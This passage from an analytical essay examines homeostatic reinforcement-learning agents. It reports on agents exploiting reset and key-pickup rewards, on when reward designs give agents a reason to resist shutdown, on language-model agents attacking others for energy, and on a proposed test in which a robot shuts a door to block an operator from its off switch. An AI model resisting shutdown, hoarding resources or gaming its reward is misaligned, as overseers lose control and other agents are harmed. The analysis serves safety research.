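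Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that even a nearly random agent uses the reset often enough to keep its needs low, so it gets most of the available relief without solving anything. The frequent relief would then make the rare reward for reaching the goal hard to learn from. This is consistent with the logs, in which nearly every agent reached the goal by chance early in training but few learned to reach it reliably.

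Some agents without a reset action found another exploit, which Metoyer calls farming. They kept dropping the key and picking it up again, because each pickup relieved a need. In DoorKey with normalisation on, no agent did this at a growth rate of 1/160, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. Farming didn't benefit the agents, because their other two needs stayed near their maximum. As Pihlakas's argument predicts, having several needs removed the incentive to satisfy just one, but many agents still farmed.

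Metoyer recorded predictions before each round of experiments. They covered 23 hypotheses, of which these nine failed:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| A formula combining need growth, discounting and reward size predicts how many agents farm | Lowering the discount factor should have left at most 2 farmers in 10, but 7 farmed, as before |
| Agents don't farm if each event pays only once per episode | The scoring rule counted 10 of 10 as farmers, but it had mislabelled agents that only let time run out |
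| Agents farm because they start before they first find the goal | Starting them near the goal left 10 farmers in 20, against 9 without this help |
| A bigger bonus increases farming, and normalisation cancels the effect of size | Without normalisation, no agent farmed at any bonus size |
| Needs that grow back speed up learning | Agents first solved the puzzle after a median of about 312,000 steps, against 283,000 when needs didn't grow back |
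| Normalisation increases repeated resetting | Every agent with a reset used it repeatedly, with or without normalisation |
| Agents keep resetting at a cost of 0.1 and fail the task | Metoyer expected 3 of 20 to solve it, and all 20 did |
| Farming also appears in KeyCorridor | No agent was still farming at the end of training |
| Agents partly learn to reach the goal and then lose the ability | Only 7 of 77 did, against a predicted minimum of 20% |

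Metoyer tested one learning algorithm, PPO, with almost the same settings throughout. Changing the setting that controls how strongly PPO favours random behaviour might matter a good deal for agents that stayed nearly random. The dates of the recorded predictions are also self-reported. Still, the study distinguishes whether a limit on reward makes cheating a bad policy from whether a learning algorithm finds a better one, and the first can be true without the second.

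### Having something at stake

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 that machines should regulate themselves much as living bodies do. They suggested that such a machine could have something like feelings to motivate and evaluate its behaviour, and that this might help it adapt when the world changes. Man, Damasio and Neven put the idea into practice with a neural network in *Need is All You Need* (2022). They object that earlier homeostatic systems only kept an arbitrary number within a range and were never at risk themselves.

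Their network classifies images of handwritten digits, and the digits can change its learning rate, which sets how much it adjusts its connections after each example. Digits 0 to 4 lower the rate and digits 5 to 9 raise it. About once every 100 images, the network decides whether to "ingest" the current digit. To decide, it trains two simulated copies of itself on recent images, one at the current rate and one at the changed rate, and ingests the digit if the changed rate gives better accuracy.

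Man and colleagues tested a homeostatic network under concept shift, in which the relation between images and labels changes. They repeatedly swapped the labels of two kinds of digit, so that every 0 might be labeled "nine". Without swaps, a network with a constant learning rate was the most accurate, but the homeostatic network was only slightly less accurate, and the gap stayed small up to about 10 swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 images, the constant network's accuracy fell almost to chance while the homeostatic network's kept improving. The results were similar for images of clothing. When calm periods alternated with periods of frequent swaps, the homeostatic network had the best average accuracy, but its learning rate stayed high after the frequent swaps ended, which made it less accurate in calm periods.

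The network may have benefited from trying out learning rates on recent data and keeping the better one, rather than from being vulnerable. In the published pseudocode, the change in learning rate depends on the digit that the network predicts, not on the true one. If it mistakes a 2 for a 7, it tests a higher rate and adopts it if it works better. A mistake therefore doesn't expose the network to an effect that it failed to predict, although Man and colleagues describe this danger as the point of the design. Their comparison networks either kept a constant rate or changed it at random, and they didn't test standard methods that adjust learning automatically, such as Adam. A comparison with a network that tested rates in the same way, but without linking them to the digits, would show whether vulnerability adds anything. In its NeurIPS conference abstract, *Need is All You Need* claims only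 that vulnerability "can confer some benefits".

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument for vulnerability. An agent with a body is part of the world it acts on, so the world can damage its sensors, its limbs and even its ability to learn. It can also die, which means entering a state that no action can get it out of. The paper argues that to avoid death for as long as possible, the agent should maximise its empowerment, a measure of how much its actions can influence the future, which is zero once it is dead.

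They derive both general ability and care from this. An agent that wants to keep its options open in a changing world needs to understand causes, because habits that suit one situation may fail in the next. It should also avoid actions it can't undo. Other agents can increase or reduce its options, and a group that cooperates can often reach more possible futures than its members could alone. Helping another agent can therefore be a good long-term strategy. As an agent learns to treat reliable partners as predictable extensions of itself, it may come to protect them too.

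The argument is weakest where it moves from valuing useful partners to caring about others. An agent that helps others because they increase its own options has no reason to help someone who can do nothing for it, such as the frail patient of a care robot. It may also benefit from restricting a rival. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that agents may do this for short-term gain but argue that it often backfires. Whether it does depends on how much the agents need each other. They also concede that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown. Humans are a difficult case for the theory, since they are vulnerable and mortal but still go to war. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) similarly note in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that copying the human brain would reproduce human faults along with strengths, and they recommend copying only selected features, such as the capacity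 for cooperation.

### Concern for others

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite experiments by Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man as support, but the results also suggest that a shared risk of death isn't enough to produce care. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man separated knowing about another's need from being affected by it. One agent could observe its partner's internal state. Another couldn't, but its own drive included its partner's:

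$$D = D_{\text{self}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

A further agent had both, and a control had neither. All of them learned with PPO.

In the simplest world, each agent's energy is high or low. High energy drops to low with a 10% chance at each step, and only food restores it. One agent has the food and can either eat it or pass it to its partner, which can't act. If either agent stays low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends for both. The drive is about 0.05 at high energy and 3.0 at low energy. Suppose the agent with the food has high energy and its partner has low energy. Passing the food means a 10% risk of its own energy dropping, which raises its expected drive by about 0.29. Without coupling, it gets no immediate benefit. With coupling, feeding the partner lowers the agent's own drive by half of the partner's 2.94 drop, or about 1.47, so it gains by helping.

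Only the agents with coupled drives learned to keep their partners fed. Agents that observed the partner's state without coupling did no better than the control, and their episodes stayed short. Agents with coupling alone passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it, while those that could also observe the partner passed food more selectively, when the partner's energy was low.

Yoshida and Man then placed the partner at one end of a short corridor and the food at the other, so that helping meant carrying food along it. The active agent now saw an outward expression, similar to a facial expression, instead of its partner's state. The same fixed function produced each agent's expression from its energy level. The active agent trained a decoder on its own expressions and energy levels, then used it to estimate its partner's energy. The table shows the average number of steps for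 which both agents survived, over 20 trials. Where there are two figures, the agent observed either the raw expression or the decoded one.

| Connection to the partner | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observes its state | 356 or 342 | 368 or 295 |
| Coupled drive | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625 or 2,812 | 1,125 or 1,182 |

With a trained decoder, the pair survived about six times as long with coupling as with observation alone, and seven to eight times as long with coupling and observation together. The partner used 0.003 units of energy per step and died at 1 unit below its set point, so it would last about 333 steps if it started at the set point and never ate. The agents that only observed it therefore gave it little or no help. Coupling also worked with an untrained decoder, which Yoshida and Man didn't expect and don't explain.

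In a larger world where both agents could move, accidents sometimes left one of them unable to. In one example, an agent with a coupled drive fetched food for its stranded partner, which could then move again. Agents without coupling didn't learn to help in this world either.

The experiments show that a homeostatic agent can learn complicated ways of helping once its partner's need affects its own drive. They don't show that homeostasis produces concern for others, because the designers wrote that concern into the drive and chose its weight. Agents without this coupling also had needs and could die, and their partner's death ended the episode for them too. They still didn't help, probably because their reward counted only changes in their own energy and included no penalty for the episode ending.

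Coupling could also give an agent a new reason to tamper. If its drive depends on how distressed its partner looks, the agent can lower that drive by changing the partner's expression instead of feeding the partner. Yoshida and Man's agents had no action that would let them do this.

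## Whether homeostatic agents protect themselves

Yoshida and Man's agents without coupled drives let their partners starve, even though a partner's death ended the episode for them too. They could have prevented this but had no incentive to. An agent can therefore learn to feed itself without learning to keep its own episode from ending.

Self-preservation-like behaviour is any behaviour that keeps an agent working, whatever its cause and whether or not the agent wants to survive. The term covers both a robot that drives to its charger and one that locks its owner out of the room containing its off switch.

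### Four behaviours that look alike

| Behaviour | What the battery robot does | What it must represent |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a variable | Docks when its charge is low | Its charge, and which actions raise it |
| Avoiding damage | Keeps away from the top of the stairs | A link between a situation and a harm that hasn't happened yet |
| Guarding resources | Keeps another robot off the charger | Its own later need for the charger, and the other robot's effect on it |
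| Resisting shutdown | Blocks the way to its off switch | That a shutdown is coming, that it can prevent it, and that being off will affect what it values |

These representations don't have to be explicit forecasts. A model-free agent can store the link between stairs and harm as a low value for the top step. Restoring a variable doesn't even require learning, as Grey Walter's robot tortoises showed.

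Guarding a charger is harder because a robot with a full battery gets nothing from the charger at that moment. The robot has to value the charger for a need it will have later and connect that need with what another robot is doing now.

Resistance to shutdown requires all three predictions in the last row. Suppose the owner reaches for the switch just as the robot sets off for its charger across the room and moves out of reach. Someone who watched only the robot's movements could easily mistake this for resistance, but the robot left only because its battery was low. It would have made the same trip if the owner had been asleep.

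A robot that predicts its shutdown may still have no incentive to avoid it, because while it is off it uses no charge and its motors stay cool. Whether shutdown increases or decreases the robot's total reward depends on how its reward function treats the end of an episode.

### What an ending costs

In a task that never ends, an agent that maximises drive reduction also minimises its discounted deviation from the set point. Now suppose the episode ends at step $T$, by death or shutdown, and no reward counts after that. The same regrouping of terms as before gives

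$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t = D_0 - \gamma^{T-1}D_T - (1-\gamma)\left[D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-2}D_{T-1}\right]$$

The term $\gamma^{T-1}D_T$ is new, and it vanishes only if the episode ends at the set point.

To see how much this term matters, compare an agent that stops at step $T$ with drive $d$ and an agent that stays at drive $d$ from step $T$ onwards. The second agent pays

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=T}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}d = \gamma^{T-1}d$$

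which is exactly what the first one pays. Ending at drive $d$ costs the same as staying at $d$ for ever. As far as this reward is concerned, to shut an agent down is to freeze its internal variables where they are.

An agent that stops now gets no further reward, so stopping has a value of 0. The value of continuing is the present drive minus the weighted average of all later drives. The agent gains by continuing only if it can expect to be closer to its set points, on that average, than it is now.

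Take $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent at drive 4 that could eat and settle at drive 1 gains 3 by continuing. An agent at drive 0 that would drift to 1 and stay there loses 1 by continuing, so it does better to stop. (These are sums worked from the formula, not results from trained agents.)

When a homeostatic agent is at its set point, its drive is zero and can't fall any further, so continuing to run is worth at most 0. If its reward contains nothing but drive reduction, an agent whose needs are all met therefore never has a reason to resist shutdown. A hungry agent that expects a meal does have a reason to resist, because eating would reduce its drive.

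The reward can even favour shutdown. Suppose the robot has 80 units of charge, its set point, but its charger is permanently broken. If it keeps running, it loses one unit per step until it stops for good, which gives a discounted return of about −55 with $\gamma = 0.99$. If it presses its own off switch, its return is 0.

Starvation is different because it happens far from the set point. A robot whose battery runs out ends at a drive of 80, and is penalized as much as if it stayed at an empty battery forever. The drive therefore penalizes this kind of death without the designer having to add a separate penalty. But the penalty rises no faster near an empty battery than anywhere else. Living forever with one unit of charge means a drive of 79, which is hardly better than dying at 80. For an animal's body, the difference between nearly starving and starving is much sharper.

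A programming error can make dying more rewarding than eating. If the simulator resets the internal variables to their set points before it computes the last reward, the drive after death is zero. An agent at drive 4 then receives a reward of 4 for dying and 3 for eating.

### Bonuses, penalties and the sign of the reward

Rewarding the fall in drive and penalising the drive itself lead to the same best policy if the task never ends, but not if it can end. The table compares four rewards for the agents above, again with $\gamma = 0.9$. The agent that continues reaches drive 1 at the next step and stays there.

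| Reward | Continue from drive 4 | Continue from drive 0 | Stop now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in drive | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Minus the next drive | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Fall in drive, plus 0.2 for each further step | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Fall in drive, with a penalty of 2 for stopping | 3 | −1 | −2 |

Under a plain penalty on drive, an agent that stays at a drive of 1 is penalized by 1 at every step, for a total of 10. Stopping brings no penalty, so even the hungry agent with a meal in front of it does best to stop.

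A survival bonus or a death penalty can reverse the sated agent's preference. The agent loses 1 by continuing. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, a bonus of 0.1 per step is worth 1 in total, so any larger bonus outweighs the loss. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the threshold falls to 0.01. A designer who adds a small reward for staying alive, perhaps to help the agent through early training, can give it a reason to resist shutdown that it didn't have before.

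*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that whether an idealised reward-maximising agent avoids death depends on the sign of its rewards. The paper defines death as the moment after which the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. For a reward-maximising agent, this is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, in which the reward is always 0. An agent that knows its environment therefore seeks death if all rewards are negative, but avoids certain death if all rewards are positive or zero and some other action has a value above zero.

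An agent that earns 0.6 at every step expects a total of 6 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and prefers to live. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes it expect −4 and prefer to die. The same subtraction wouldn't change the best policy in a task that can't end. Drive reduction produces both positive and negative rewards, so neither theorem determines whether an agent prefers to live, and the expected total has to be calculated for each case, as above.

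Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could apply their result by giving an agent negative rewards, so that it would destroy itself once it was able to, before it became dangerous. They concede that a suicidal agent is also a safety risk and would need a safe way to destroy itself.

The idealised agents in Martin and colleagues' theorems assign probabilities to their next observation that can add up to less than 1. The theorems depend on interpreting the shortfall as the probability of death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions this interpretation and proposes treating the shortfall as ignorance about what comes next. The choice of interpretation changes how such an agent should value its options, but it doesn't affect the table above, where the episode simply ends.

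### Learning about death without dying

An agent that has never died has no direct experience of death. Martin and colleagues conclude from this that an agent that learns by updating probabilities will judge its world to be safer the more danger it survives. Suppose an agent starts out thinking it equally likely that its world is safe and that its world kills it with a 10% chance at every step. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the deadly world a probability of only about 11%, even if that is the world it lives in. Only observing its own death would correct this estimate, and the agent can't do that.

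But this applies only to risks the agent has taken. If it has always stayed away from the edge of a cliff, it can't learn anything about jumping from its own survival, and it may go on believing that a jump would kill it.

Engineers usually work around the problem in simulation by restarting the episode after the agent dies and keeping what it had learned. Animals and real robots can't be restarted this way. Keramati and Gutkin proposed a way for the agent to learn to avoid lethal states without ever visiting them.

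Their evidence is the simulation described earlier, in which an agent that started 30 units from its set point never strayed more than 40 units from it in a million one-unit steps. They also ran 100,000 agents for 1,500 steps each. The agents' average settled at the set point, and the largest deviation was 61 units.

Keramati and Gutkin explain this by the rarity of long runs in one direction. An agent that has not yet learned anything chooses at random, so the chance of ten moves in a row in the same direction is $2^{-10}$, about one in a thousand. It will almost certainly turn back before it gets far. When it returns to a place, it has already been punished for moving outwards from there, so it is less likely to do so again.

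The punishment must be the main reason the learners didn't move further out. An agent that moved only at random could still wander a long way without any long runs. After 1,500 steps it would typically be about 39 units from its starting point, and around one in 10,000 such agents would be more than 150 units away. The learners never got more than 31 units further out than they began.

The result depends on the variable changing in one-unit steps. To reach a deviation of 61, an agent has to pass through every smaller one, and it receives a slightly larger punishment each time. An agent would get the same kind of warning from a slowly rising body temperature, but not from a cliff, a poison or an off switch, where a single action takes it from an ordinary state to death or shutdown. The simulated variable also never declined by itself, so the agents didn't have to find food to stay alive.

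The simulation also had no lethal state. The agents generally avoided extreme deviations, and Keramati and Gutkin inferred from this that they would have avoided death. None of the 100,000 agents would have died if the viability bound had been 65, but at least one would have if it had been 50. The mechanism is a plausible way for an animal to learn not to overheat, but it gives an agent no reason to avoid a shutdown that happens without any rise in drive.

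### Agents that seek variety

Some theories do without rewards for particular things and derive survival from a wish for variety. According to the maximum occupancy principle, proposed by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, an agent tries to make its future actions and states as varied as possible. The measure of variety is entropy, so its reward at each step is

$$\alpha\,H(A \mid s) + \beta\,H(S' \mid s, a)$$

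Here $H(A \mid s)$ is the entropy of the agent's choice of action in state $s$, $H(S' \mid s, a)$ is the entropy of the next state, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. A living agent that chooses evenly among four actions gets $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, from the first term when $\alpha$ is 1. In the simulations, a dead agent stays in one state and gets 0 from then on, so the agent avoids death to keep more actions and states available to it.

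Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, objects that this gets the physics backwards, because a real body that dies falls apart and mixes with its surroundings, which raises entropy. If the remains take on one of 1,000 arrangements at random at every step, the second term is worth $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, with $\beta$ at 1, and an agent that seeks variety should favor death. Kiefer concludes that such an agent needs a boundary between itself and the world before it has any reason to live.

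The published simulations already contain that boundary, because they separate the agent's actions from the world's states. By default, as Kiefer notes, they set $\beta$ to 0, so only the variety of actions counts, and a dead agent takes no actions. Any engineer who builds a robot makes the same division when listing its motors, so Kiefer's point is mainly a problem for the claim that survival follows from entropy alone.

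The list of internal variables defines a homeostatic agent's boundary. According to Kiefer, active inference agents avoid death because leaving their set points raises their free energy. This too is protection against deviation, and it leaves open how such an agent should treat being shut down while at its set points.

### Almost any goal is a reason to keep working

A homeostatic agent may guard its charger for a reason that has little to do with homeostasis. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that a rational system with nearly any goal will acquire certain subgoals nobody gave it. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) lists four of them: to become more efficient, to keep its goal from being changed, to gain resources, and to avoid destruction or shutdown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called the idea instrumental convergence. A chess program whose only goal is to win has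 a reason to stay on during the game, because it can't make moves when it is off.

Chin stresses that the argument is conditional. It implies only that a system capable of working out the consequences may have a reason to protect itself, not that every AI system will. The argument also doesn't require the system to have feelings, a body or an internal variable.

In the termination sums with $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that earns one point for a coin at every step always expects 10 points from continuing, while a homeostatic agent at its set point expects at most 0. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts more resistance to shutdown from the coin collector than from a sated homeostatic agent. It would be a mistake to attribute a homeostatic agent's self-protection to its needs without first checking what an agent with an ordinary goal does in the same situation.

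*Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (2026) puts the distinction in symbols. An agent for which survival is a final goal maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}[\text{alive}_t]\right]$$

where the term after $\gamma^t$ is 1 while the agent is alive and 0 afterwards. An agent for which survival is a means maximises the usual discounted reward, and staying alive merely helps. The paper argues that behaviour alone can't separate them.

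This seems too strong. The two agents behave alike when survival serves the task, but a tester can set up a case where it doesn't. If a newer robot will deliver the parcels faster once the old one is off, an old robot that cares only about deliveries should accept shutdown, while one that values its own running time should not. In this paper's scheme, a homeostatic agent values survival only as a means, because its reward depends on drive and not on time alive, though a survival bonus would make it value survival partly for its own sake.

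Language models have sometimes resisted shutdown in tests. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates this evidence as weakly positive and finds that it does not yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler reactions to the test setup.

### Language models with an energy level

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave language models something closer to an internal variable. Their agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures that compete for food. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and a food source supplied 50. An agent died when its energy ran out. Agents could share energy with their neighbours, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. At every step, the model received a text description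 of its agent's energy and surroundings and chose an action.

Masumori and Ikegami didn't instruct the model to survive, but their prompts weren't neutral. They told the model that it would "die" without energy and could "attack and kill" others to get some, and they asked for its "thoughts and feelings". They report that milder words for attacking gave similar results in preliminary runs.

In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials. When the researchers added a sentence telling the model that it was a player in a simulation game, the figure fell to 16.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of the trials with or without that sentence. According to the results table, Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in half of the trials without the sentence and never with it, but the paper's text reverses these results.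 The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

Masumori and Ikegami don't state how many trials they ran. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, and the reported averages and standard deviations also fit six trials per condition. If they ran six, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials and then in one of six. A gap that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the extra sentence had no effect. More trials would not have been expensive. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), a related study of whether models put their own survival ahead of harm to people, reports 570 simulations with 11 models that cost less than 30 dollars in total.

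Another test put survival in conflict with a task. A lone agent received a prompt to fetch treasure to the north within 20 steps. In one version the path was clear, and in the other it led through poison that would make the agent "die soon".

| Model | Attacked when starving | Went for the treasure, safe path | Went for the treasure, poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 50% | 33.3% |
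| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 100% | 83.3% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human writing gives language models survival instincts, but a single instinct doesn't fit these results very well. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half of its trials but always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its energy away while starving but usually refused the poison.

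The poison test also has a simpler explanation. The agents may have turned back because the model's predictions made the task look impossible. An agent that dies on the way can't bring back the treasure, so even an agent whose only goal was the treasure would have had little reason to set out. The agents that went ahead advanced only about 7 squares on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, which suggests that many of them did die before reaching the treasure.

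Most importantly, the models' weights were fixed, no reward depended on the energy level, and the level was a number in a prompt. In the terms used here, the models observed an internal variable without being rewarded for it. GPT-4o attacked because of its training on text and the wording of the scene, so its behavior isn't evidence for or against homeostatic reward.

All eight models date from May 2025 or earlier, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment on models from 2026. The closest study is *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), in which five small open models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, used energy for every word fragment they generated and regained it by answering exam questions. A model that ran out was inactive until another model donated energy to it. These prompts did make survival the primary motivation, and they also told each agent to maximise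 either its own energy or the whole group's. Each version ran five times for 30 rounds.

With the selfish goal, no agent ever donated in the main experiment. With the group goal, the model Gemma4-E4B used 29% of its actions to donate and ran out of energy in two of five runs, which it never did under the selfish goal. When Hansen and colleagues let agents cancel a job's reward for 10 units of energy, only one model did so, four times. This sabotage is not quite comparable to the killings on the grid, since the saboteur gained no energy and no agent died permanently.

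Both groups of agents had been told to survive and could see the same energy readings. One sentence in the prompt about whose energy mattered determined whether they protected themselves or gave their energy away. Prompted agents therefore seem poorly suited to studying how having an internal variable affects behavior, because the instructions have a much stronger effect.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

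A homeostatic agent might protect itself because its reward depends on its internal variables, because it has a model that predicts them, or both. Training four versions of the battery robot in simulation would separate the effects of the reward and the model. Two robots would receive a reward equal to the fall in drive, with a set point of 80 units, and two would receive 10 points for each parcel. One robot in each pair would have an internal-state model that predicts its charge and whether it will still be running. All four would have the same body, battery reading and model of the room, and their episodes would end without extra penalty when the battery ran out.

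Occasionally an operator walks towards the off switch, and the robot can block the way by shutting a door, which loses it 1 point. The robot is tested at its charger, which supplies 10 units per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a homeostatic robot with 20 units has an expected return of about 58 points from staying on, so it should shut the door. With 80 units its expected return is 0, so it should leave the door open. A parcel robot's expected return is at least 8.5 points at either level, so it should shut the door every time. If resistance depends on charge in the homeostatic robots but not in the others, the reward causes the difference.

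To test the effect of the model, the experimenter would first train all four robots without any shutdowns, then add to the internal-state models the fact that pressing the switch stops the robot. Robots with such a model could start blocking the operator immediately, while the others would first have to experience shutdowns in training. If the robots with a model resisted early under both kinds of reward, that would suggest the model was the cause.

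Adding a staircase and a rival that uses the charger to the same world would let the experimenter score damage avoidance and guarding separately from resistance to shutdown. Each version would need dozens of separately trained robots, since Metoyer's agents often failed to find the best policy even when it was clearly better. The experimenter could also give some of the homeostatic robots a survival bonus of 0.05 per step, which adds up to 5 points, enough to make a robot with a full battery shut the door.

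The clearest test would be to break the charger when the battery is at 80 units. A parcel robot should then use its remaining charge to make three more deliveries, while a homeostatic robot that has learned its reward properly should press the off switch.
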